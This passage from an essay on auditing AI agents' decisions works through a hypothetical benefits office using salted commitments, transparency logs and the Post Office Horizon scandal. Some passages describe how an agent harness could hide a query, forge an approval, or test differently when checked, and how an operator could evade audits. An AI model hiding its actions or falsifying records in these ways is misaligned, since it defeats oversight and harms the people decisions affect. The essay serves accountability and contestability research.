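Aqua Security's *Tracee's Security Model* describes a recorder that runs inside the Linux kernel. It captures events before ordinary programs can manipulate them, and while it is active, even programs with full administrative rights can't evade it by normal means. Its protection is weaker against an attacker inside the kernel. Zhang objects that such tools record files opening and programs starting but can't link these events to the agent's individual tasks. A kernel recorder might show that the office's machine connected to the register twice,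 but it would normally capture only encrypted data from the second connection, so it couldn't show that the reply was 1,400.

Zhang assumes that the machine's owner wants an accurate history and that the agent is the threat. This is reasonable for a person with an agent on a home computer. If the claimant had used such an agent to apply for housing support, PunkGo could help the claimant work out what the agent had sent. But the benefits office, whose honesty is in question, owns the machine its agent runs on and could switch the recorder off.

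PunkGo handles approvals better than the office's harness. The owner can require a person's approval for certain actions. When an agent attempts one, PunkGo records the request and holds the action, then records the person's answer as a separate event. If the owner has set a time limit and nobody answers within it, PunkGo treats this as a refusal, whereas a harness with a timer might have approved r6. Under PunkGo's rule, the office would have kept paying the rent until somebody responded. But a recorded approval would show only that someone had used the official's account.

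### How the records fit together

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposed in May that the user, the agent and each service record their own part of a run. It is an individual Internet-Draft and was updated in September. The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* is a request for a session to discuss forming a working group on the subject.

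In the rent case, the official who approves decisions is on the user's side and the income register and payment system are services. For the disputed records, the three accounts would contain:

| Record | Official | Agent | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| r2, the query | Nothing | The queries the harness recorded | The queries the register received |
| r3, the reply | Nothing | 1,900 euros | The reply the register sent |
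| r6, the approval | The approval the official gave, if any | The approval the harness recorded | Any approval the payment system received with the order to stop the rent |

The parties' records are linked by a shared identifier, which the agent sends with each request. Each party records it with a reference to the event that led to the action. The lawyer could give the register the identifier from r2 and ask for everything filed under it, including the second query. A harness could hide that query by giving it a different identifier, so the lawyer should also ask for every query about the claimant on 3 March.

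In the draft, attestation shows whether a record is authentic, meaning that it came from the stated software and environment, and a transparency log shows whether the record existed as claimed. If the approved harness wrote the wrong income in March and the office anchored the record that day, it would pass both checks, and only the register's own record would reveal the mistake.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz would let the agent's host keep the audit records. To guard against collusion, they suggest either an independent recorder or a transparency log. Of the two, only the recorder can contradict a false account, since a log preserves false accounts along with true ones.

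They acknowledge that their architecture can't help if a service refuses to record what happened or if the operator colludes with everyone involved. For r2 and r3, the claimant can still consult the register. For r6, the office employs the official and runs both the harness and the payment system, so all three accounts come from the same organisation. The official could sign approvals with a smart card issued by another public body, which would at least prevent the harness from forging them. Without such a signature, the lawyer's best option is to ask the official whether they opened the case.

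## Publishing proof without publishing personal data

A log can help the claimant only if the office has added something derived from the record to it, and log entries are public and permanent. The record is confidential because it contains the claimant's identity number and earnings. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, the office must also erase such data once it no longer needs them.

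A log's keeper could later delete an entry's content and keep only its leaf hash without breaking the proofs, but anyone who had already copied the log would still have the content. The office therefore needs to publish something that reveals no personal data from the start.

### Guessing what a bare hash hides

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, but anyone can run it forwards on a guess. Suppose the office publishes the hash of a nine-digit identity number. There are only 10⁹, or a billion, such numbers. A program that computes ten million hashes a second, which an ordinary laptop can manage, tries them all in

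10⁹ ÷ 10⁷ = 100 seconds

and finds the one that matches.

A longer record is not much safer if the guesser knows most of it. Suppose a landlord knows the standard wording of r3, the claimant's identity number and the hour of the run. The landlord must still guess the income, one of perhaps 10,000 whole amounts, and the exact second, one of 3,600. Trying all 36 million combinations would take less than four seconds.

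Anchoring only the root of a batch does not remove this risk, because inclusion proofs contain hashes from lower in the tree. The proof for r3 starts with the leaf hash of the record beside it. If the harness handles several cases at once, that record may concern another claimant, and anyone who receives the proof can try to guess the record's contents from its hash.

### Adding a salt

The usual remedy is to hash each value together with a salt, a random number that the office keeps secret. Reilly, whose draft also proposed completeness attestations, computes a commitment for each field of a record:

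c = H(name ‖ 0x00 ‖ salt ‖ 0x00 ‖ value)

The salt must have at least 128 bits, come from a secure random source and never be used twice. Someone who doesn't know the salt would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values for every possible income. At ten million hashes a second, testing a single income would take around 10²⁴ years.

The commitment also prevents the office from claiming later that it recorded a different value. To open a commitment to 1,900 as 1,400, the office would have to break SHA-256 by finding a second salt that gives the same hash. The hash includes the name so that the office can't open last year's income figure as this year's.

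Reilly designed this for a register of an organisation's AI systems, not for records of decisions about people. The draft excludes logs of individual model calls and forbids commitments to people's identifiers or to a model's inputs and outputs. Using the formula for r3 therefore goes further than Reilly recommends.

### Opening one field of r3

Suppose r3 has four fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
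| clerk | The register employee who last edited the entry |
| id_number | The claimant's identity number |
| income | 1900 |
| time | 10:04:10 |

The harness draws four salts, computes four commitments, and places the commitments in alphabetical order as the leaves, b0 to b3, of a small Merkle tree. The nodes above them are B01 and B23, and the root is F3. F3 then replaces r3 in the run's tree.

The claimant wants to check the income, but the office may have no right to reveal the clerk's name. It sends the lawyer the field name, the value, the salt for that field, and the hashes b3 and B01. The lawyer computes

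c = H("income" ‖ 0x00 ‖ salt ‖ 0x00 ‖ "1900")
b2 = H(0x00 ‖ c)
B23 = H(0x01 ‖ b2 ‖ b3)
F3 = H(0x01 ‖ B01 ‖ B23)

and continues from F3 up to R8 as before. The two extra hashes reveal nothing about the clerk, because they depend on salts the lawyer doesn't have.

Reilly calls such a package a selective disclosure response and requires the organisation to sign it. The recipient must also check that the record is in the register, since an opening alone proves only that someone signed a value. The signed part names the recipient so the organisation can trace a leak. Naming the recipient would catch only a careless leaker, because the value, salt and hashes still verify if the signature is left out. An expiry date has the same weakness.

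Field commitments also let the lawyer check for missing records without seeing other people's data. The office can hand over F0 to F7, the field roots of all eight records, instead of the whole run. The lawyer recomputes R8 from them to confirm that no record is missing, but can read only the fields the office has opened. Reilly would also publish the field names, so the lawyer can see that r3 has a field called "clerk" and argue for access to it.

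### Destroying the salt

Once the office no longer needs r3 and is no longer legally required to keep it, it can follow Reilly's erasure procedure. It destroys the value and the salt in every copy it controls, including backups. It then logs an erasure record that gives the field, the time and the reason without identifying the person. The commitment stays in place, and every proof that passes through it still works.

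Destroying the salt is the essential step, because anyone who still has it can find the income by trying 10,000 amounts. Without the salt, nobody can connect the figure of 1,900 to the commitment, even if the figure survives in an old email. Reilly warns that short values remain guessable after erasure, but this is true only if somebody still has the salt. According to the draft's own security section, nobody can search without it.

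Reilly's worked example goes too far in the other direction, with a verifier in 2034 who can confirm that an erased field cannot be opened. Such a verifier could confirm that the office logged an erasure, but not that every copy of a 16-byte number is gone. Anyone who received an opening before the erasure may still have it, as Reilly acknowledges elsewhere.

An office that has anchored unsalted hashes cannot add salts to them later. Even if it destroys the original records, others can still guess what a record said and check the guess against the old hash.

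### Whether the law counts this as erasure

Reilly considers the legal question unsettled in every jurisdiction. The closest European guidance is *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The guidelines became final in July, after a consultation on the 2025 draft. They concern databases without central management, so they don't directly cover a transparency log with a single operator. But the difficulty is the same, and a regulator would probably reason similarly.

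The guidelines give some support to an office that wants to rely on destroying salts. The EDPB accepts that erasing data held off the chain may be enough to prevent future identification. It also accepts that once a good salt is destroyed, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data, provided that the hash algorithm remains secure and the salt never leaked. If nobody can make the link, the entry is anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

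A September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), *EDPS v SRB*, points to the same conclusion. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The CJEU held that the comments were still personal data for the SRB, which could match the codes to people. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, as long as it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters in another way, such as by cross-checking against other data. By this reasoning, a salted commitment is personal data for the benefits office while the office has the salt, but may not be for a stranger who reads the log. Once the office destroys the salt, the commitment may no longer be personal data for the office either.

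A stricter reading is also possible. The EDPB states that a salted hash is still personal data, and it advises against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain because requests for erasure or correction are then hard to fulfil. It doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse. Commenters asked it to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant, but its consultation report (EDPB, 2026) lists these requests among the misinterpretations it did not adopt.

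But the ruling also treats coded data as personal when an organisation passes them on and can't rule out that the recipients have reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. Publishing entries in a public log passes them on to everyone, including an auditor who kept an old opening. The case concerned a duty to inform people, rather than a duty to erase their data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft, expressly give no guidance on laws that require an organisation to erase the original data.

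The office's argument seems stronger if the salts were random, every copy of them is gone and nothing else in the entry identifies the claimant. No court has tested this argument, and it fails for an unsalted hash. While the office still has the salts, it needs a legal basis for the commitments, as for its other personal data. The CJEU assessed the SRB's duty to name recipients from the SRB's own point of view at the time it collected the comments. The office should therefore tell applicants about the log on the application form, even if the log's keeper can't read anything about them.

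If the claimant wants the income corrected, the office's task is easier. The EDPB accepts that in some cases a later entry can cancel an earlier one, even though the earlier one stays visible. The office can log a corrected r3 and keep the original as evidence of the mistake.

### How well a commitment must hide

The EDPB is most positive about "perfectly hiding" commitments, which reveal nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power. It considers such a commitment useless once the data and the secret are gone. Reilly's formula with a 128-bit salt isn't perfectly hiding, because someone who could try every salt would almost certainly find that only one income matches the commitment.

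A longer salt would come very close. With 512 bits, about

2⁵¹² ÷ 2²⁵⁶ = 2²⁵⁶

salts would fit each possible income, so even an unlimited search couldn't tell which income was the real one. This assumes that SHA-256 behaves like a random function, and it costs 48 more bytes per field. Pedersen commitments hide perfectly by design, but the common versions rely on elliptic curves to hold the office to its value. An office that could break the curve could open r3 as any income it liked, which is a poor trade for evidence after the warnings of December 2026.

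The definition of personal data may change. On 21 October the Council, which represents the EU's member states, agreed its position on a package of amendments to the GDPR. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council would keep the current definition and add an article on coded data that reflects the CJEU's ruling. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the privacy group noyb reads the text as narrowing the definition, so that coded identifiers would regularly fall outside the GDPR. The European Parliament has not yet adopted its position. Under either reading, the amendment would help the log's readers more than it would help an office that still has the salts.

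### What strangers can still learn

A commitment hides a value, but the rest of the entry can still reveal information. If the workload identity in the office's Rekor entries is "housing-review-agent", anyone can see from each entry that the office has reviewed somebody's housing support. A neutral name would reveal less.

If officials sign approvals with a smart card and the signatures go into the log, anyone can count how many cases each key approved and see at what hours. The EDPB treats a public key as personal data, subject to retention limits, when it can be linked to a person. The official's signature should therefore be a committed field inside r6.

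The timing of an entry can reveal the outcome of a case. If the office immediately anchors only the runs that stop a payment, anyone who sees an entry outside the hourly schedule can infer that the office has just stopped somebody's payment. A neighbour who knows when the claimant's case came up can work out whose payment it was. The office could instead get a private timestamp for the urgent run at once and put the run in the next public batch. If it rewrote the run before the batch closed, the new version could get only a later timestamp.

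The number of entries also reveals information. If the office anchors each run separately, a sudden increase may reveal a new campaign of reviews. In Reilly's example, a burst of suspension records exposes an incident before the organisation announces it. Reilly recommends anchoring records in batches on a fixed schedule, and padding optional fields to a uniform set because a missing field can also be a clue.

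Service receipts have a similar problem, because the token's hash and the signing service stay readable even in Sello's encrypted receipts. If the office uses one token for months, a stranger can follow everything the agent does with participating services. A new token for each run prevents this, but then anyone, not just the lawyer, can count the queries to the income register in a single claimant's case. Separate tokens for each service would break the link between receipts from different services, but the lawyer would then need the office to provide a list of the tokens.

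The office should not judge these clues by what an average reader would notice. In its draft on anonymisation, the EDPB cites an earlier case in which the CJEU assessed a press release from the viewpoint of investigative journalists. The EDPB also warns that identification usually gets easier over time, as techniques improve and more information becomes available.

### An operator that destroys its own proof

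Destroying a salt protects a claimant's privacy, but the office can also use it to stop the claimant from checking disputed evidence. Suppose that on 21 May, the day after the appeal, the office destroys the salt for the income field in r3. It can still produce a document that gives the income as 1,900, but the lawyer can no longer check that figure against R8. Because each field has its own salt, the office can make only the disputed figure uncheckable and leave the rest of the record checkable.

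The office may even present this as compliance with data protection law. Hicks mentions that Uber cited privacy concerns to impede drivers seeking information about the system they worked under. Reilly's erasure record would at least show that the office erased the field one day after the appeal. But the office writes the reason in that record, and the record can't name the person who asked for the erasure, so only the claimant can say whether there was ever such a request.

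Salts can also disappear by accident, since they look like meaningless data. Extra copies take little storage. An agency that writes 100,000 records a day, with four fields per record and a 16-byte salt per field, produces 6.4 megabytes of salts a day. Computing all the salts from one master key would avoid storing them, but it makes erasure much harder. While the key exists, the agency can recreate any salt it has destroyed, and if it destroys the key, it loses every salt it hasn't stored separately.

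An outside custodian could keep copies of the salts, but with both the salts and the commitments it could guess every claimant's income. Splitting each salt into three shares is safer, because any two recover it and one alone reveals nothing. The office, an ombudsman and a claimants' association could hold one each. The ombudsman then couldn't read the records alone, and the office couldn't make them impossible to check by destroying its own share. Erasure would require at least two of the three to destroy their shares.

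The claimant should have a copy too, because most of the data are the claimant's own. With four fields in each of the eight records, the run has 32 commitments and 32 salts, which take up

32 × (32 + 16) = 1,536 bytes.

This is about half of what the largest QR code can hold, so the office could print the salts in one on the decision letter, leaving out the salt for the clerk's name and any others that protect somebody else. Because short values are easy to guess, this would help the claimant if the office later destroyed r3. The lawyer could try every plausible income with the salt from the letter until one matched the commitment.

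## What a person needs to contest an automated decision

The claimant's lawyer can use the salts from the decision letter to show that the office anchored an income of 1,900 euros on 3 March, and the claimant can use a payslip to show that the true figure was 1,400. But the rent payments remain stopped until somebody with the authority to overrule the office reviews both pieces of evidence.

A record is contestable if the affected person can obtain it, check it, dispute it and have it corrected, and if it preserves the dispute. Publishing a record doesn't make it contestable, because the office could still quietly reword it and ignore complaints. Anchoring r3 isn't enough either. The office can no longer change it without detection, but the claimant may never see it, and any errors in it remain.

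Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, use "contestability" for systems of governance that both permit challenges and respond to them. They are writing about the public's power over AI companies, but an individual claimant needs a response just as much, because being allowed to appeal doesn't help if nobody reads the appeal.

### Six conditions for a challenge

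| The person must be able to | In the rent case | What anchoring adds |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that software took part in the decision | The letter mentions the agent | Nothing, since a hash in a log notifies nobody |
| Get the record | The office hands over r0 to r7 | A little, since the office can't deny having records if their root is in the letter |
| Check that nobody has altered it | The lawyer recomputes R8 | Most of the proof |
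| Find the inputs and the rule | 1,900 euros, against a limit of 1,600 | Proof of which rule existed in March, if the office anchored that too |
| Reach somebody with the power to correct the decision | A tribunal can order the office to pay | Nothing |
| See the correction recorded | A new entry replaces r3 | Proof that the office can't quietly withdraw the correction |

Anchoring helps most with the condition that operators advertise most, but it doesn't help people learn that an agent was involved or give a tribunal the power to change the decision. A claimant who doesn't know about the agent won't ask for its records, and if the tribunal can only recommend a correction, the office still makes the final decision. Some laws give people a right to an explanation, which helps them find the inputs and the rule.

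The UK Post Office scandal shows what can happen when an organisation has a well-protected record but most of the other conditions are missing.

### The Post Office's audit store

Subpostmasters run branches for the Post Office, a state-owned company. In 2000 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system operated by the technology firm Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should have. If the till contained less, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible for the shortfall and required them to cover it.

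The Post Office relied on these figures to prosecute people until the autumn of 2013, according to the public Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* gives the inquiry's estimate that the Post Office prosecuted about 1,000 people, of whom only 50 to 60 escaped conviction. Some 236 went to prison. A 2024 Act of Parliament has quashed 611 convictions, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026).

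Horizon kept an audit store of every keystroke made in a branch, according to *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the High Court's ruling on the system's reliability. The store followed the "write once, read many" principle, under which nobody should be able to change data after it is entered. The Post Office's expert called the store the gold standard for branch accounts.

The Post Office rarely looked at the audit store. Fujitsu kept the store and charged hundreds of pounds for each request above a yearly allowance. In disputes the Post Office usually relied on management data instead, much of it from a system called Credence. Credence didn't capture every keystroke, and its timestamps differed from Fujitsu's by an hour. In 2011 the auditors E&Y found that several users could change Credence's reports without any documented request, test or approval.

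At the Lepton branch in October 2012, a customer paid a telephone bill of £76.09. Credence recorded that the subpostmaster had then reversed the payment. The Post Office demanded the money and he paid it, but he denied reversing anything and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer eventually checked the audit data, which showed that the subpostmaster was right. Fraser points out that if he had paid without disputing the charge, the Post Office would have kept money it wasn't owed and nobody would have investigated. The audit data was enough to clear him without being anchored in a transparency log, but somebody had to read it.

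The judge found that subpostmasters couldn't properly trace the cause of a shortfall without the Post Office's cooperation. They could print their own transactions for 42 days, later extended to 60, but the till rolls for a busy branch could be very long.

### What insiders could change

Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. Horizon's chief architect confirmed in court that an inserted transaction could look as though the subpostmaster had made it. An access role called APPSUP let its holder do more or less anything. Everyone in Fujitsu's support centre had this role for many years, although internal documents recorded that they weren't supposed to have it.

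The experts counted 2,175 uses of APPSUP between 2009 and 2019, but they couldn't establish what most of them were for. Fujitsu kept no logs of its most powerful users before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs showed only when somebody signed in and out. Staff also filled in forms when they altered branch data, but they wrote a fair number of these afterwards, and in many cases the person who raised the form was also supposed to monitor the change.

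Fraser nonetheless describes the audit data as complete and accurate, and as the best evidence of what happened in a branch. This is a little hard to reconcile with another passage of the judgment, which lists gaps and duplicates in the audit store among the failures of Horizon's controls. Later evidence also suggests that the description is too generous.

That evidence came from the Apex Corner branch. For a subpostmaster's appeal, Fujitsu supplied spreadsheets of audit data for March and April 2008. The subpostmaster also had a separate report on Giro cheques, a second writer's account that had survived by luck. It listed 13 transactions missing from all the spreadsheets. Gerald Barnes of Fujitsu explained to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that the transactions had been stuck on the branch's counter terminal in March, and that the support centre discovered this in April and put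 them back into the system by hand. In evidence reported by The Independent, Barnes said it was "highly likely" that the error would never have come to light without the subpostmaster's report.

Data could also change between the store and the courtroom. A Fujitsu witness told the inquiry he had seen extracts that looked as if someone had filtered them and put them into Excel, according to The Independent's *Fujitsu staff feared mistakes being made as Post Office used 'manipulated' data*. After the move to Horizon Online, introduced in 2010, the extraction tool stopped removing duplicate records. According to The Independent, a Fujitsu executive warned colleagues that the company was supplying duplicates as evidence and that nobody could tell them apart.

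### How a faithful record could convict

Suppose a bug makes Horizon count a £500 delivery of cash twice. The system calculates that the till should contain £500 more than it does, and the audit store faithfully preserves the calculation. A prosecutor can then argue as follows:

1. Horizon shows that the branch should have £9,500.
2. The till contains £9,000.
3. So £500 is missing.
4. The subpostmaster is responsible for it.

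Nobody has altered the record, but step 3 follows only if Horizon calculated the £9,500 correctly. An expert might find the double count by comparing the keystrokes with the total, but checking only that the total hadn't changed since it was calculated would not reveal it.

The subpostmaster's objection wouldn't be in the record either, because Horizon had no way to enter a dispute. Its chief architect testified that this was deliberate. For a shortfall above £150, the subpostmaster could put in the money at once or "settle centrally", which meant paying it over time. To open for the next trading period, they had to complete a statement that used Horizon's figures. The Post Office argued that this statement amounted to an agreed account, but the court rejected this in 2019.

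Courts also presumed that the computer had worked properly, and Fujitsu held the evidence against that presumption. It kept a log of known errors but disclosed about 5,000 entries only in September 2019, months after the trial had ended. By then even the Post Office's expert accepted that there was strong evidence that at least 12 bugs had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. The judge concluded that there was a material risk that Horizon itself had caused a given shortfall between 2000 and 2017.

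Anchoring would have changed part of this. If each terminal had anchored its transactions as they happened, and printed the latest hash and a running count for the subpostmaster, later edits and insertions by Fujitsu would have been detectable. The terminal at Apex Corner had lost its connection to the central system and might not have reached an outside log either, but a printed count would have shown that transactions were missing. Anchoring the log of known errors would have let the claimants prove how many entries existed and demand all of them.

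An anchor would not have corrected a total that a bug had miscalculated from the start, and it would have made the prosecution's evidence look more convincing. Nobody can now say how many shortfalls came from bugs and how many from Fujitsu's interventions, because the firm's records of its interventions are too poor.

### Transparency and compliance checks

In *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*, Hicks (2022) draws on Horizon to argue that software enforces rules on people, as law does, but usually lacks law's procedures for disputing a rule and how someone applied it. Hicks therefore asks which technical mechanisms give people something to use in court.

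A compliance check tests whether a system followed a rule chosen in advance, and often returns only a pass or a fail. It helps an honest operator demonstrate good conduct. Hicks doubts that it helps the people affected by the system's decisions, for several reasons. The rule may be wrong. If the system breaks the rule, the person harmed may get no evidence of how. The operator supplies the inputs and can supply false ones. Software can also behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's did when it detected an emissions test.

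A transparency mechanism records what the system did and leaves others to evaluate it. They can then find differences between the rule the operator announced and the one the system enforces, including differences nobody thought to test for. Hicks notes that proving Horizon's accounting code ran correctly would not have been enough. If the accounts were right but the screen showed a wrong figure, a subpostmaster might create a real discrepancy by trying to correct it by hand.

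Hicks compares two designs for overseeing officials' access to private data. One produces a cryptographic proof that the officials followed the procedure, along with some statistics. The other, which Hicks helped to design, logs every request, lets auditors read the whole log and lets individuals read the entries that concern them. The proof protects confidentiality better since it reveals less, but the log is more useful when officials break the rules, because somebody can see what they did.

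The other court case in the paper concerns drivers whom Uber had banned for alleged fraud. As Hicks describes it, the Amsterdam District Court allowed British drivers to challenge the ban and ordered Uber to disclose information including the data its algorithm had used. Some systems that judge drivers depend on customers' ratings, which may reflect racial bias, and on face-recognition checks, which sometimes fail. Testing the software before release can't establish that neither problem affected a particular driver, so the driver needs the data from their own case.

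Both cases support the claim that disclosure helps people win disputes. They are weaker evidence that logs help, because a court had to force the disclosure in each case. The Post Office already had an excellent log by the standards of its time, but the log did little for subpostmasters until more than 500 of them sued together. Transparency seems necessary for this kind of challenge, but somebody must also be able to compel the operator to disclose the records.

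### Fixing the rule in advance

One of the approaches Hicks criticises comes from *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues, 2017). It was meant to let people verify that an organisation had applied the same rule to everybody, and had chosen it before seeing their cases, even if the rule had to stay secret. A tax authority, for instance, can't publish exactly how it picks returns to audit.

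Write f for the rule, x for a person's data and y for the decision. Before it decides any cases, the organisation publishes a commitment to the rule,

C_f = Commit(f, s),

where s is a secret salt. When it decides a case, it publishes the decision y and a commitment to the data,

C_x = Commit(x, t),

and gives the person t, so that they can check which data it used. It also publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is that the organisation knows an f, s, x and t that match the two commitments and satisfy

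y = f(x).

The person can check the proof without learning the rule. A court or regulator can order the organisation to open the commitment C_f, and can then decide whether the rule is lawful. If the organisation changed the rule in April, it could not present the new rule as the one it committed to in January.

The income rule in the rent case isn't secret, so the office could anchor its text and let the claimant do the comparison. If the office had used the full method, and the register had sent 1,400 euros but the agent had misapplied the rule, the office could not have produced a valid proof on 3 March, because 1,400 is below the limit. The missing proof would have exposed the mistake before anybody had a reason to alter r3. If the agent had worked from 1,900, the proof would have passed. It would also have passed with a false approval in r6, unless the rule required an official's signature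 as an input.

An AI agent makes the method harder to apply. If the model decides whether the claimant is over the limit, f includes the model's billions of weights and its instructions, and proving the calculation takes far more computation than proving a comparison of two numbers. The agent also chooses what to look up, so it helps determine x. The office would do better to let ordinary code apply the limit and prove only that step.

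Hicks objects that a judge who sees only such a proof gets no explanation beyond "computer says yes". That criticism is fair if the claimant receives only the proof. It is weaker if the office also hands over the inputs, because the proof then settles one question and the parties can focus on the income figure.

### From a log to a remedy

In the 2023 survey, Hicks divides a log-based transparency system into four parts. Logging records what the system did. Sanitisation removes or hides what readers shouldn't see. Release and query mechanisms determine who can get which information. The information then leads to consequences through external mechanisms, such as courts, regulators and public debate.

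An operator can defeat the system at any of these points. The benefits office could leave the second query out of the log, or destroy the salt for the income field and give data protection as the reason. It could answer the claimant's request with thousands of irrelevant entries, or require a separate request for each entry. Even if it did none of these things, the claimant would still need a tribunal that accepted the records as evidence. The survey takes two general threats from earlier work on transparency: an organisation may control what becomes visible, and it may prevent people from finding the information about themselves.

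Hicks also argues that the log should be stored independently of the system it describes, because people may need it after the system or its operator is gone. This makes sense for an agent, since the office might change suppliers long before a case reaches its final appeal.

Estonia has applied the logging part on a national scale. By the government's account, it began testing a system called KSI in 2008 and put it into service in 2012. KSI protects the health, property, business and inheritance registers, among others. Registers send KSI only hashes. Every second, KSI's servers build one Merkle tree over the hashes from all their users, add its root to a chain of the earlier roots, and return an inclusion proof for each entry. The operator periodically publishes in newspapers a value that depends on the whole chain, so if someone rewrote an old entry, the chain would no longer match the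 printed value.

This protects an heir if a clerk later tries to alter the registration of a will, but not if the clerk registered the wrong will to begin with. Estonians can also look up online which institutions have consulted their data in participating registers. That may be more useful than the hashes to somebody who wants to challenge an official, because they can learn something they can complain about.

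### Correcting a record without erasing it

If nobody can change an anchored record unnoticed, a correction has to be a new entry that refers to the old one. In the rent case, the entries might be:

| Entry | Written by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | The claimant | The hash of r3, the word "disputed" and commitments to the figure of 1,400 and the payslip |
| d2 | The tribunal | The hash of d1 and a commitment to the ruling |
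| r3b | The office | The hash of r3 and a commitment to the corrected income |
| r7b | The office | The hash of r7 and a record that the rent and the arrears have been paid |

The original r3 stays in place, and its inclusion proof is still valid. Later readers can see that the office relied on 1,900 euros in March, that the claimant objected in May, and who decided the matter.

The claimant must be able to write d1 without the office's permission. Horizon allowed corrections through added entries called "transaction corrections", and in many years the Post Office issued more than 100,000 of them. But only the Post Office could issue them, and the one at Lepton charged the subpostmaster for a reversal he hadn't made. A log that accepts statements from anybody avoids this problem, though it will also accept mistaken and malicious disputes. Readers should therefore treat "disputed" as a reason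 to look further, not as a judgement about who is right.

Corrections also have to reach the people who rely on the record. Suppose that in September another agency's agent requests the claimant's income from the office and receives r3 with a valid inclusion proof. The proof shows that r3 is in the log but not that r3b has replaced it, which is the same problem of missing records.

The Hicks survey describes a structure that can solve this, called a verifiable log-backed map. The log's keeper maintains a second Merkle tree, with a fixed place for every possible 256-bit key, and records each new root of that tree in the log. The key for r3 could be a hash of its reference number and a salt, and the value stored under that key would be r3's current status: valid, disputed or replaced. The agency's agent could then refuse any record that arrived without a recent proof of its status.

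The tree has 2²⁵⁶ places, but almost all of them are empty and their hashes are known in advance. When it holds a million records, a proof typically needs only about 20 hashes that the reader can't compute alone, about as many as an inclusion proof needs in a log of that size.

Someone still has to check that the keeper updates the map whenever the log receives a dispute or correction. A claimants' association could do this for its members by looking up the status of each record they have disputed.

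After correcting r3, the office also has to reconsider r4 and r7, which depended on it, pay the arrears, and tell anyone it gave the wrong figure to. If the mistake came from the income register, the body that runs the register must correct its entry too, or the agent will read 1,900 again at the next review.

### Preserving a false accusation

A permanent record may harm the person it concerns even after a correction. If an agent wrongly reported a claimant for fraud, the claimant would reasonably want the accusation deleted, and an entry marked "replaced" might still make a future official suspicious.

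Much of this harm is avoidable. Salted commitments hide the accusation from strangers who read the log. The office can give its ordinary staff and software only the corrected version, and erase the original once nobody needs it.

It is hard to decide when nobody needs the evidence any more. A person seeking compensation may have to prove the false accusation they would otherwise want to forget. The Justice Gap reports that in the Post Office case, a parliamentary committee feared the authorities would overlook many eligible victims because their records were incomplete. Other people may also need the evidence. Hicks explains that when courts considered the Horizon cases one at a time, no defendant with limited resources could establish that the system was unreliable. The pattern became visible only when hundreds of cases came together.

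The person accused should therefore have the main say over when the office erases the details, and should receive a complete copy before it does. If the office erased each mistake as soon as it had corrected it, its agent would look more reliable than it was. To avoid this, the office could keep an anonymous count of corrected decisions and their causes, which would also let other claimants see that a fault had recurred.

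### Proofs that few people can check

Few claimants can verify a Merkle proof, and many lawyers can't either. If a dispute depends on one, the claimant has to trust an expert, and the office can probably afford a better expert. The Lepton subpostmaster hired a forensic accountant over £76.09, which few people would do. City AM reports that the subpostmasters who sued together settled for £58 million, most of which went on legal fees.

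A free program can do the hash calculations in a second and report each result in ordinary language, and an ombudsman could run it for people who don't want to. Judging whether the harness had a fault takes far more skill. In the Horizon trial, the two experts disagreed about how many bugs there were and even about which questions to answer. The claimants' expert and his team had examined about 7,500 of Fujitsu's error records, almost ten times as many as the Post Office's expert, and the judge, Fraser, found his conclusions more reliable. But Fraser also relied on documents that anybody could understand, including a Fujitsu employee's remark in 2006 that a bug had "been around for years".

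An operator should preserve and disclose its staff's plain-language notes about faults along with the hashes. A claimant can't recompute a root hash by hand, but can read a note saying that the harness sometimes includes back payments in monthly income and see at once why that matters.

Cohen and Suzor name three things that public challenges to AI systems require: the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and information from independent sources. All three would help here. An association can pay one expert to examine a fault that affects hundreds of its members. A tribunal can appoint an expert who works for neither side, and a public register can supply its own record of what it sent. The office chose to use an agent and to protect its records with cryptography, so it should pay for an independent examination when a claimant has a credible objection. Otherwise, many claimants would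 find it cheaper to accept a wrong decision than to have the proof behind it examined.

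## Legal duties to keep logs and the weight of anchored records as evidence

Before a tribunal can weigh r3 against the claimant's payslip, the office must have kept r3 and the claimant must have obtained it. The benefits office pays in euros, so this section assumes that EU law governs the rent case. British and American law differ on some points, especially on what a court may presume about a computer record.

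### What the AI Act requires operators to log

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it or has it developed, from its deployer, which uses it. An office that buys an agent is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both. The Act's logging duties cover only "high-risk" systems, including those in fields listed in Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* mentions access to essential services as one such field. The annex covers systems that help public authorities grant, reduce or withdraw benefits, so it would cover the rent agent.

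Three provisions deal with logs:

| Provision | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The provider, when designing the system | Make the system able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

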